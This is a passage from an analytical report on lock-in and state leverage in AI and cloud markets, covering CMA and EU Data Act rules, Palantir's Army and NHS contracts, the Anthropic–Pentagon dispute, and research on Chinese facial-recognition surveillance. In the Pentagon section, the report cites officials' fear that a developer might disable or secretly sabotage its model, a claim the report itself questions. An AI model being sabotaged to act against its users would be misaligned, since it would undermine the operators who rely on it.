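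Competitors disagreed about whether this was enough. Mark Boost, who runs the small British cloud company Civo, doubted that voluntary arrangements would have any real effect, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*. The commitments to the CMA are non-binding, as Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* points out, although a customer can enforce its own contract. Smaller suppliers also complained that the largest ones had unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants.

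In October 2026 the CMA checked progress and said AWS and Microsoft still had more to do. It wants customers to be able to manage logins across several clouds and move systems between them more easily (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). In November it began asking software developers for evidence on both subjects (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026).

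The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licences, so in May it opened a separate investigation into the company's business software. It now proposes to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, covering Windows, Office, databases and security tools. It also plans to examine whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. An office that already depends on Microsoft for its documents and logins may take Copilot simply because it is there. Microsoft disagrees and says its products, including Copilot, are open to other companies' software.

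The deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). That is more than three years after the cloud investigation began, and the CMA would still have to write the rules. If British spending on cloud services keeps growing at 30 per cent a year, it will more than double every three years, so customers would have far more to move by the time the rules protected them.

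### The European Union's right to leave

The EU's Data Act regulates switching between cloud suppliers. It came into force in January 2024, and most of its rules began to apply on 12 September 2025. A supplier can now require no more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave, and must then normally complete the move within 30 days. If that is technically impossible, the supplier can take up to seven months. Suppliers of basic computing must help the customer get equivalent results from its new supplier. Those that sell finished software must provide open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format.

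Until 12 January 2027, suppliers may charge customers for switching, but only what the switch costs the supplier. After that date, they may not charge for switching at all. The ban does not cover penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a supplier could recover some of the lost charges through those penalties. Customers who use several clouds continuously will still pay for moving data between them, at cost.

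The law affected suppliers before these rules applied, and outside Europe too. Google announced free transfers for departing customers worldwide on the day the Act came into force, and AWS and Microsoft followed within about two months. The CMA's *Appendix N* gives the conditions they attached. AWS customers had to get approval before moving their data and delete whatever they left behind. Microsoft customers had to cancel every subscription before applying for a refund, and the offer did not cover moving a single service. IBM planned to charge European customers cost price but made no such promise to British customers. Some of these conditions no longer apply, but they show why a legal right to free transfers protects customers better than an offer the supplier can change.

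Suppose transfer fees make up 10 of the 60 it costs to move in the earlier example. If the fees disappear, the customer will tolerate an extra charge of about 17 a year, down from 20, so most of the lock-in remains. The rules on interfaces and data formats could reduce it much more because they cut the engineering work, but regulators will find them harder to enforce than a ban on a fee.

### Which parts of the AI industry are most concentrated

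Regulators on both sides of the Channel have focused on the cloud, but Akimitsu (2026) argues in the economics paper *Artificial Intelligence* that the most concentrated markets are those for the things AI data centres are made from. The paper measures each market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A market with one supplier scores 10,000 and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

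| Market | Largest share | Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of leading AI models | One developer, 19% | 1,149 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Three companies, 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | Three companies, 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | One company, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 8,100 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC (Taiwan), 90% | 8,100 |
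| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | About 10,000 |

Most of the figures come from market-research firms and government statistics for 2024 and 2025. Akimitsu has published the data and the code. Where a source groups small suppliers together, the calculation leaves out the squares of their market shares, so the scores are, if anything, too low.

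The overall pattern is convincing, but the low scores for AI models and cloud computing are less reassuring than they look. The model figure comes from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. Its customers can switch models very easily, so they are the least likely to be locked in. Akimitsu acknowledges that the figure covers one platform and is not a census.

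The cloud score depends on how broadly one defines the market. The CMA's figures for basic computing give a higher score. Even at the bottom of each range, the squared shares of Microsoft and AWS (30 per cent each) and Google (5 per cent) add up to 1,825, which is above the American threshold before counting any other supplier.

Scoring each market separately also misses companies that are strong in several. Amazon, Microsoft and Google design chips, rent out computing, and build or invest in AI models. In the talk *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ramzan Ali, a policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, calls the cloud the neglected part of the industry for this reason. He says that cloud companies have favored start-ups they invested in over others when allocating computing. His proposed remedies include requiring cloud companies to treat customers equally, as governments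 once required of the railways.

Akimitsu's most useful point is that the upstream supplier of a minor input can threaten more by cutting off supply than by raising the price. If an input accounts for 0.1 per cent of a product's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by only about 0.1 per cent. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so a higher price hardly matters, but a chipmaker that can't get any may have to stop production. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States the following year.

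This kind of control comes from processing minerals rather than having large reserves of them. China has about a third of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93 per cent of the graphite, and it has 1.3 per cent of cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of the cobalt. Companies in other countries could build refineries, but they risk the dominant producer cutting prices until they fail. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived.

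### The prosecutor's email

An organisation can also lose a cheap service that it can't do without. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The order named the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, so American companies could no longer provide services to him.

In May, court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss email provider. Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

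The two accounts are compatible, since the court kept its Microsoft services while Khan lost his. Microsoft's statement leaves open who disconnected him, and the court said little publicly. Microsoft may have done it, or the court may have removed him so that Microsoft could keep serving everyone else. If the court did it, that would be a clear case of Hirschman's influence effect, because the court would have acted without anyone having to cut it off.

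Either way, the American government held most of the leverage. Microsoft gained nothing and had good reason to fear that the episode would frighten European customers. Lock-in gave Washington a way to put pressure on a court that the United States has never joined. Rules that make it easier to switch suppliers would not have helped much, since Amazon and Google have to obey the same sanctions.

Microsoft had already promised, in April 2025, to go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Such a promise is worth something, but a company that loses its case must obey. European organisations have also begun to look for alternatives:

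- In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government.
- The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving its civil servants' email off Microsoft's software that month, under a plan that predated the dispute.
- The European Commission invited bids for up to €180 million of cloud services and asked bidders to show how far they were exposed to foreign laws.
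- The Commission also opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should come under the EU's strictest competition rules for digital companies.

The sums are tiny compared with the £10.5 billion that British customers alone spent in one year, but the court's move shows that a fairly small organisation can leave if it has a strong enough reason. The CMA has said that the government should decide how far Britain depends on foreign technology, so the CMA's measures will reduce this risk only incidentally.

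### Do large suppliers deserve their customers?

AWS says that cloud computing has dramatically reduced costs and given customers more choice and flexibility, according to TVBEurope's *UK Competition and Markets Authority calls for increased competition in cloud market*. Much of this is true. The CMA agreed that the largest suppliers have lower average costs than small ones, and customers told it that the suppliers offered quality and innovation. A start-up can spend an afternoon using rented machines that it could not afford to buy.

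Large suppliers can also spend more on security and fix a flaw for all their customers at once, though a mistake can expose all of them. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. A US government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and that its security culture was inadequate. Most organisations running their own email would probably be easier to break into, so the breach is a stronger argument for having several good suppliers than for leaving the cloud.

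Neither advantage depends on making it costly to leave. If Microsoft and AWS are cheaper and safer than everyone else, they will keep most of their customers after transfer fees disappear and licences become portable. Their better argument is that common standards could slow them down, because a supplier has less reason to invent a feature if it must work on every cloud. Customers told the CMA that they valued the suppliers' new products and wanted to keep them. This is a good reason to standardise logins and data formats before more specialised tools, but it doesn't justify charging competitors more than retail customers for the same software.

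### If progress stops or the money runs out

If AI stopped improving tomorrow, most of this lock-in would remain, although today's coding agents could still help customers move.

If investors lost their money, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could fall back on their older businesses and would keep most of these customers. But if an independent AI developer closed, its customers would have to pay the cost of moving all at once, while others were doing the same, and the easiest place to go would often be the cloud they already use. The Data Act gives them a right to leave a supplier, but that is of little use once its servers have been switched off. Keeping a tested copy of their data and an open-weight model that can do the essential work would protect them better.

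Remedies against cloud suppliers are slow but partly effective. Regulators can remove fees and change licence terms, which are among the few parts of the switching cost that suppliers set themselves. British customers got free transfers partly because of a European law, without any binding order from their own regulator. The remedies are weakest when a government uses a supplier to put pressure on a foreign customer, because neither the customer's courts nor its voters have any say over that government.

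## Palantir and long government contracts

Palantir is an American company that sells data software to armies, intelligence agencies, police forces and hospitals. An agency that leaves Palantir has to move its data and rewrite some of its software, as a business does when it changes cloud supplier, but it also has to rebuild much of the way its staff work. Palantir's agreements with the US Army and the English National Health Service (NHS) give it leverage that it would have even if the AI in its products were quite modest.

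### What the software does

Large organisations keep their records in many systems that do not work together. A hospital may have its waiting list, operating-theatre timetable, staff rotas and list of free beds in four separate systems. To set up Palantir's software, engineers first build connections that copy data from each system, and write rules for matching records that refer to the same person. They then define a common set of objects, such as patient, operation and bed, and the links between them. Palantir calls this layer the ontology. The engineers also set who may see or change each object, and build the screens that staff use all day. When a patient cancels an operation, a scheduler can see who else is ready for surgery and whether a surgeon and a bed are free, and can fill the slot.

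The common layer saves a lot of work. Twenty systems would need up to 190 connections if engineers joined every pair directly, but only 20 if they joined each system to one layer. The layer also makes Palantir hard to remove. A customer can copy its records into a competitor's system fairly easily, but it must also recreate the matching rules, objects, permissions and screens, because most of them run only on Palantir's software. Meanwhile, staff still need the old system to treat patients or plan operations.

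An organisation could have become dependent in this way before chatbots existed. The NHS platform includes AI through a component called the Artificial Intelligence Platform, as the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) told an MP in August. AI can deepen the dependence, because an assistant that books operations needs the same objects and permissions as the schedulers. But a hospital that switched off the AI would still need the platform to run its theatres.

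### The US Army's agreement

On 31 July 2025 the U.S. Army merged 75 contracts, 15 direct and 60 related, into a single agreement with Palantir (U.S. Army, 2025). The agreement lasts ten years and is worth up to $10 billion, though the Army has not promised to spend that much. Army programmes order what they can afford from one catalogue with set unit prices, according to Defense-Aerospace's *U.S. Army Consolidates Software Buying Under $10B Deal With Palantir* (2025).

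Officials have a good case for merging the contracts. Palantir was a subcontractor on some of the earlier work, and the new agreement removes the fees the Army paid to the companies in between, according to OrangeSlices AI's *US Army cuts out middle man, inks $10B Enterprise Service Agreement* (2025). One large buyer can also get bigger discounts than dozens of separate offices. An official told Breaking Defense that the Army could now buy software "a la carte" instead of in a standard package (*Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal*, 2025).

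The set prices matter more than the discounts for the Army's dependence on Palantir, because they leave the company little room to charge more for anything in the catalogue before 2035. The difficulty comes at renewal, when the Army will have to negotiate over everything at once and a failure to agree would disrupt all of the work. When it had 75 contracts, it could let one lapse and see how it managed.

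The agreement also makes Palantir the easiest company to buy from. In the U.S. Army's *Smarter Acquisition*, an official says that buyers no longer have to "spend months haggling over terms and prices". An officer with an urgent need will often prefer ordering from a catalogue to running a competition that might take half a year. Orders that go beyond the work in the original contracts are still subject to competition, which is probably the Army's best protection. The strength of that protection depends on what officials count as new work, and the 75 original contracts already cover a wide range of work.

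Four months before the deal, the Army had cancelled plans for a separate $10 billion software purchase that many companies could have competed for, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025). The timing does not prove that the Palantir deal replaced that purchase, but Palantir's competitors lost a large opportunity shortly before it gained one.

Ownership is another weak point. When the Pentagon buys commercial software, it normally gets the same licence as any other customer, which allows it to use the product but not to hand the code to a competitor. The Pentagon knew this problem could arise with AI, and in August 2025 it published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the Pentagon's strategy was coherent until its dispute with Anthropic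 a few months later.

### The English health service

In November 2023 NHS England gave a group led by Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years to build the Federated Data Platform, which connects records from separate NHS systems. The group's other members were Accenture, PwC, NECS and Carnall Farrar, according to City AM's *NHS*. The official award notice listed £182.2 million for a period ending in February 2027, when the government could leave the contract.

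NHS England said that no company could access health data without its explicit permission. That addresses a privacy concern but has little to do with the cost of leaving Palantir. The NHS could control every patient's record and still have no right to give another company the rules and screens that make the records useful. To switch suppliers cheaply, it would need those rules and screens in a form that a competitor's software could run.

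The platform is spreading among NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. By spring 2026, 123 of the 205 trusts (60 per cent) were using it, according to Particle.news' *UK Studies Removing Palantir From NHS Data Platform*. In February a minister had said in the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS Trusts* (2026) that the programme was on track to support adoption by 85 per cent of trusts by March. The two figures may define adoption differently, since a trust can sign up well before its staff use the platform.

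Ministers confirmed in the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS England* (2026) that trusts do not formally have to join. But under national planning rules, every trust is expected to be using the core products by 2028/29, according to the department's *NHS* (2026). A trust that does not join would have to justify that decision to the people who set its budget.

The NHS credits the platform with more than 110,000 extra operations, an average of about 900 for each of the 123 trusts, and a 6.8 per cent fall in the number of patients waiting over 28 days for a cancer diagnosis. How much of either gain is due to the platform depends on what hospitals would have achieved without it, and they were already under heavy pressure to shorten waiting lists. Trusts that joined early may also have been better run than the others.

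MPs and medical staff dispute the platform's value and effectiveness, as Marsden (2026) reports in *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract*. Some users told critics that it was awful to use, according to TechRadar's *'NHS users report that it is awful to use'*. Imperial College London is leading an independent evaluation, which should be much better evidence than the NHS's totals or the complaints. Its final report is due in 2029.

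### A break clause that was hard to use

In March 2026, when ministers were considering ending the contract early, Palantir's UK head, Louis Mosley, warned that doing so would "harm patient care", according to Digital Health's *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* (2026). Mosley had an obvious interest in keeping the contract, but he may well have been right, because hospitals that had moved their theatre schedules onto the platform would have had trouble if it had stopped in February 2027.

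Critics often argue both that the platform brings few benefits and that the NHS cannot escape it. Both claims can be true, even though a customer can normally drop a useless product without much loss. A hospital that has given up its old tools would be worse off without the platform, even if the platform were no better than those tools.

In June, MPs called the reliance on Palantir "an unacceptable point of weakness", and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, confirmed a review, according to The Next Web's *The UK is reviewing its £330M NHS deal with Palantir*. On 16 November, the health minister James Frith announced that Palantir's NHS contract would continue for two more years and end in March 2029. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination", according to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026). The government will favour open standards in the new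 contract and wants more room for British technology. Foreign companies may bid, but Frith did not say whether Palantir could.

Campaigners disagreed about whether they had won. Good Law Project celebrated the end date in *WIN* (2026). Writing for the campaign group Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) stressed in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that ministers had continued a contract they could have ended. Palantir called the decision good news for patients and promised to invest more in Britain.

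Ministers had little choice because replacing the supplier would take a long time. Frith expects the procurement to take 18 months, so to have a new supplier under contract by February 2027, the government would have had to start in August 2025, seven months before reports that it was considering leaving. In 2026 it still had the right to leave, but it no longer had time to arrange a replacement.

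The new timetable has a similar flaw. Procurement will begin in the second half of 2027, so it will finish at the beginning of 2029 at the earliest, leaving about three months to move more than a hundred trusts. If it starts in October 2027 or later, it will finish after Palantir's contract has expired. The NHS plans to begin preparing for the change in January 2027, which will help, but its planning rules require every trust to be using the platform by the financial year that ends in March 2029. The number of trusts that need to move will therefore probably be highest when the contract runs out. Unless Palantir wins the new contract or the government changes those rules, another extension looks likely.

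Ministers will also have chosen most of the design of the next system before the independent evaluation reports.

### Assistants for a dollar

Palantir first worked for the NHS in March 2020, when it took on a pandemic data project for £1. That December the NHS gave it a two-year contract worth about £23 million, and in 2023 it won the contract for the platform. The £1 price was reasonable in an emergency, and Palantir had to compete for the 2023 contract. But by then the NHS was already using its software and staff knew how to work with it, an advantage no competitor had.

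American AI companies made similar offers in August 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each agreed to supply federal agencies with AI assistants for a dollar or less. OpenAI's price was for one year. If an agency had 20,000 staff and the normal price was $25 per person per month, its annual bill would rise from $1 to $6 million when the offer ended, for a tool that staff had come to rely on and the agency had not budgeted for.

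As with cloud discounts, the deal may still be fair if the agency can easily change assistants when the offer ends. But a start-up with a better assistant can't compete with a price of $1 and may not survive until then.

Agencies had some protection because they received several offers at once and could try more than one assistant. In February 2026, six months after the offers began, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, which was the first serious test of how dependent they had become. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Anthropic's model, Claude, immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week. The health department announced that it was turning Claude off, then on 2 March told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Agencies could evidently manage without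 an assistant that they used mainly as a separate tool.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The military found it harder to remove Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude or shut the model down, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

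In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said that no supplier should have a veto over the department and that other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

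On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused, and the government took four measures:

| Measure (2026) | Effect | Ruling |
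| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's directive, 27 February | Every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's products | Unlawful retaliation (California, August) |
| Hegseth's directive, 27 February | Military contractors must stop all business with Anthropic | Beyond his powers (California, August) |
| Designation under a 2010 law, March | Excludes Anthropic from national-security systems | Unlawful (California, August) |
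| Exclusion under a 2018 law, March | Keeps Claude out of the department's systems, including contractors' work on them | Lawful, by two votes to one (Washington, September) |

Hegseth's directive went furthest. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), which suspended it in March, pointed out that it would have barred a company whose customer-service chatbot ran on Claude from being a defence contractor. Anthropic estimated that if the measures took effect again, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and its 2026 revenue would fall by billions of dollars.

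Rita Lin, the judge in California, found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The department's only justification was a four-page memorandum that it wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their directives. The department had first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but it dropped the claim, since Anthropic has no access to a model once the department is running it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary emailed Anthropic about a new contract: "I think we are very close here."

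The department's remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version of Claude. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the department tests each new model before using it. The federal appeals court in Washington, which was considering the 2018 law, accepted the argument. Its majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. These judges were mainly deciding how far to trust the department's judgement on security. In April they had refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military decisions during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

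Lin's account of the motive is more convincing, because a government that really feared sabotage would probably not have been negotiating a new contract, or working with Anthropic on its next model, Mythos, a few weeks later. The department was right, as Lin agreed, that it need not buy from a company whose terms it dislikes, but its case for forbidding other companies to deal with Anthropic was much weaker.

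On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to rehear it, because the court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The California case was also before an appeals court in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026).

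The Pentagon has replaced Claude. It planned to finish by the end of August but took until about October because Claude was part of several systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. One of these was the Maven Smart System, an intelligence platform that Palantir runs. OpenAI, Google and xAI have gained work in Anthropic's place. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no effect on operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Sankar has a product to defend, but the Pentagon did replace one of the world's most capable AI models in about seven months, during a war, while keeping the platform that the model ran on.

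This suggests that the company that connects an agency's data has more leverage than the company that supplies the AI. When several developers sell models of similar quality, an agency can switch models and keep the same screens. If the Pentagon stopped using Palantir, it would also have to replace the screens, the permissions and the connections. If Palantir refused an order, it would therefore disrupt the government much more than if Anthropic did, though Palantir has shown little sign of wanting to refuse.

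### If progress stops or the money runs out

If AI stopped improving, Palantir's contracts would lose little of their value, because the NHS and the Army would still need their records linked. The Pentagon would find it as easy to change AI models as it did in 2026.

If investors lost their money, Palantir's share price could fall far while taxpayers kept paying for its contracts. Palantir might even gain influence, since developers short of customers would want their models on its platforms. Assistants sold for a dollar would be among the first products to disappear, because a developer that could no longer raise money could not afford to sell at that price.

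A bust would also strengthen the government's hold over AI developers. In 2026 Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because private customers brought in most of its revenue, and its valuation rose during the dispute. After a bust, a developer might depend on government contracts to survive, which would make it much harder to insist on limits to surveillance or autonomous weapons. Officials might not even need to threaten it.

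## Facial recognition and political unrest in China

Chinese police forces were buying facial-recognition software years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Facial recognition is narrow AI that matches a face in an image to one in a database. It can't do most people's jobs or speed up research, so it is far from transformative. Yet the strongest causal evidence that existing AI can strengthen a government comes from facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether the software reduced unrest, and whether selling it to the police helped the companies that made it.

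### Where unrest happened and what the police bought

The economists identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 using GDELT, a project that automatically extracts events from news reports around the world. They searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 between facial-recognition companies and the police or other security bodies. They grouped the events and contracts by prefecture, an administrative area that usually consists of a city and its surroundings. To measure innovation, they counted the software that 7,837 companies had registered with a government ministry.

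Both records are imperfect. Chinese media are censored, although the economists cite research showing that censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest. A contract with a facial-recognition company may be for something other than facial recognition, since some of these companies, such as Hikvision, mainly make hardware.

### Police buy after unrest

When a prefecture had roughly 18 more incidents of unrest, its police signed about 0.7 more AI contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. In standard deviations (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), a rise of one in unrest was followed by a rise of about 0.2 in police purchases of AI. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and faded afterwards, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

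Something else, such as a local economic shock, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To rule this out, the economists looked for unrest that depended on the weather. A storm can keep protesters at home, make it harder to move police around, or cause hardship that people protest about. The weather alone hardly predicted unrest, but it mattered on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. If two cities are equally restless and a thunderstorm hits one of them, the resulting difference in unrest is close to random. An algorithm chose the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest, and the economists used only the unrest that these predicted. This unrest led to an even larger rise in purchases, of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

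This method works only if weather affects police purchases solely through unrest. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away*, a review of 289 studies, argues that every study using weather this way is suspect, because researchers have linked weather to so many other things. A flood might damage a city's equipment, for example, and lead the police to replace it. The economists answer this objection fairly well. Their result held when they accounted for local income and government revenue, and weather alone did not predict AI purchases.

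The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers and put more of the new recruits in desk jobs. They would have had little reason to change their staffing if they weren't using the software.

### How much the software reduced unrest

Police buy the most facial recognition where they expect trouble, so simply comparing prefectures could make it look as though the technology caused unrest. The economists instead looked at how prefectures responded when the weather favoured unrest. Where police had bought one standard deviation more AI in the past, such weather had about a quarter less effect. For example, weather that would normally have led to 20 extra incidents led to about 15. Where police had built up large stocks of both AI and cameras, the effect fell by more than half.

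AI bought by schools, hospitals and public banks made no significant difference, which counts against the possibility that places with more AI were simply better governed. Past unrest did not explain the result either, and accounting for police hiring hardly changed it.

The estimated reduction of a quarter is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no reduction to about a half. It also measures how much AI dampened flare-ups, not how much it lowered unrest overall. In calendar quarters with average weather, prefectures with more police AI had barely less unrest than others. That comparison is unreliable for the reason already given, so the study doesn't show how many protests facial recognition prevented in total.

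### What the companies gained

Companies that got their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half. About five of these were for commercial customers, such as shops. Before the contract, these companies had released software no faster than others.

Police contracts bring companies money and can also bring them data. In 2018 a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people. A company with access to such records can train its algorithms on them, then apply what it has learnt to a product for shops. To separate the effect of the data from the general benefits of government work, the economists compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. The police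 contracts led to between four and ten more products than the others, depending on the method, though the lowest estimate was not statistically significant.

Companies with these contracts were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting. Only about 1 per cent of them exported, so this result is less certain. The economists found no sign that companies without contracts suffered, but they could not tell whether facial recognition had drawn money and talent away from other kinds of AI.

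### Does the loop close?

Together these results suggest a loop in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, the AI makes later unrest easier to contain, and the contracts help companies develop better products, which the police can then buy. In this industry, spending on repression funds innovation, whereas economists have often expected autocracies to be bad at innovation because inventors fear that the state will seize what they make.

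The study tests each step separately, but it does not test whether the new products made the police more effective. It measures police AI by the number of contracts, not the quality of the software. If AI reduces unrest, the police have less reason to buy more of it, which may slow the loop unless officials keep spending out of caution or because a supplier persuades them to. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

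### Software, cameras or police officers

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used different data and also found that cameras did not reduce unrest by themselves. It mapped cameras using 8.2 million street-view images and compared them with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras, but camera density alone made no reliable difference. Cameras did reduce protests within about 200 metres, though some of those protests may have moved a few streets away.

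The paper's explanation is that cameras only make people careful where they can see them, whereas facial recognition gives the police names, so they can find the organisers before a protest grows. The police still have to visit or arrest those organisers. A county-level study described in PoliSciData's *Digital Surveillance Shifts Authoritarian Tactics* found that digital surveillance led to more targeted arrests. *AI-tocracy* allows for the number of police hired but not for what they did, so it cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the arrests it made possible. This hardly matters to the Chinese government, which has both, but it makes it hard to predict what the same software would do in a country where the police need a judge's approval to detain someone.

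*Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), from Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center, describes another possible explanation, found by the sociologist Han Zhang. Chinese cities employ grid workers, each of whom watches over a small group of households, reports problems and settles disputes. Many used to neglect the work, but cities now track their phones and make them upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Zhang's team studied 51,611 contracts and found that protests fell in cities that monitored grid workers this way. *AI-tocracy* counts contracts from "smart city" and urban management offices as security contracts, so some of the effect it attributes to facial recognition may come from better-supervised staff.

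Zhang's finding also weakens the reassuring argument that people can refuse to cooperate until machines do nearly all the work. People often refuse by quietly doing a job badly, which is harder when their phones report their location, even if humans still do the work. Workers could still refuse openly and together, but that takes much more courage than skipping a patrol.

Two other studies suggest different ways surveillance might calm people. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping an Eye on the Villain*, found that crime fell faster in Chinese cities with more cameras, and that residents there were more satisfied with the government. Some people may protest less because they feel safer, but this is unlikely to explain much of the fall in unrest, since cameras without facial recognition did not reduce it. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*,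 argue that surveillance makes people follow rules in everyday life but that the effect fades as they get used to it. If so, fear of surveillance may deter fewer protests over time, though the authorities could still identify organisers.

### Selling surveillance abroad

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), by the same economists, covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021 in which countries bought this technology from abroad. China had the most deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Chinese companies were about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after accounting for the pattern in their sales of other advanced technology. There was no such difference in American sales.

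Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy facial recognition from China in years of unrest. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation raised the chance of a deal that year by seven to ten percentage points. They also bought more Chinese weapons in those years, but not more of other advanced technology. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, although they bought about twice as many surveillance systems overall.

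Countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest later had less fair elections. The economists think both probably resulted from a government's decision to tighten its control, and they do not claim that the technology made elections less fair. The association was similar, though less certain, for American technology, which supports their interpretation. Among autocracies and weak democracies, one of the 21 that imported a lot during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 others. If imports made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine.

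In a commentary, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) compared the harm from surveillance AI to pollution and argued for regulating trade in the technology. Voluntary limits cover little of that trade. Of the 23 American companies in their data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced restrictions.

This evidence does not show that mature democracies are safe from facial recognition. They may have bought it for ordinary policing and kept it under control because courts, newspapers and opposition parties were watching. If a government then weakened those institutions, it would already have the equipment.

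### What Chinese police use now

The contracts in *AI-tocracy* end in 2019. Since then, cities have connected their separate systems, and police can now search them in ordinary language. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, describes models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that let officers search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie, for example. He reports that Beijing shares data with the neighbouring city of Tianjin and province of Hebei, and the three together have about 109 million people. Police also use drones and patrol robots, though the robots are only allowed to identify suspicious behaviour, not make arrests. Since early 2025, pilot projects have fed grid workers' reports into early-warning systems, according to AsiaNews (2026).

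Weber puts the number of surveillance cameras in China at 700 million, one for every two citizens. In the University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety*, Pinghan Liang of Sun Yat-Sen University says there are about 200 million in public spaces. Weber and Liang may be counting different things, but either number is enough to cover most city streets.

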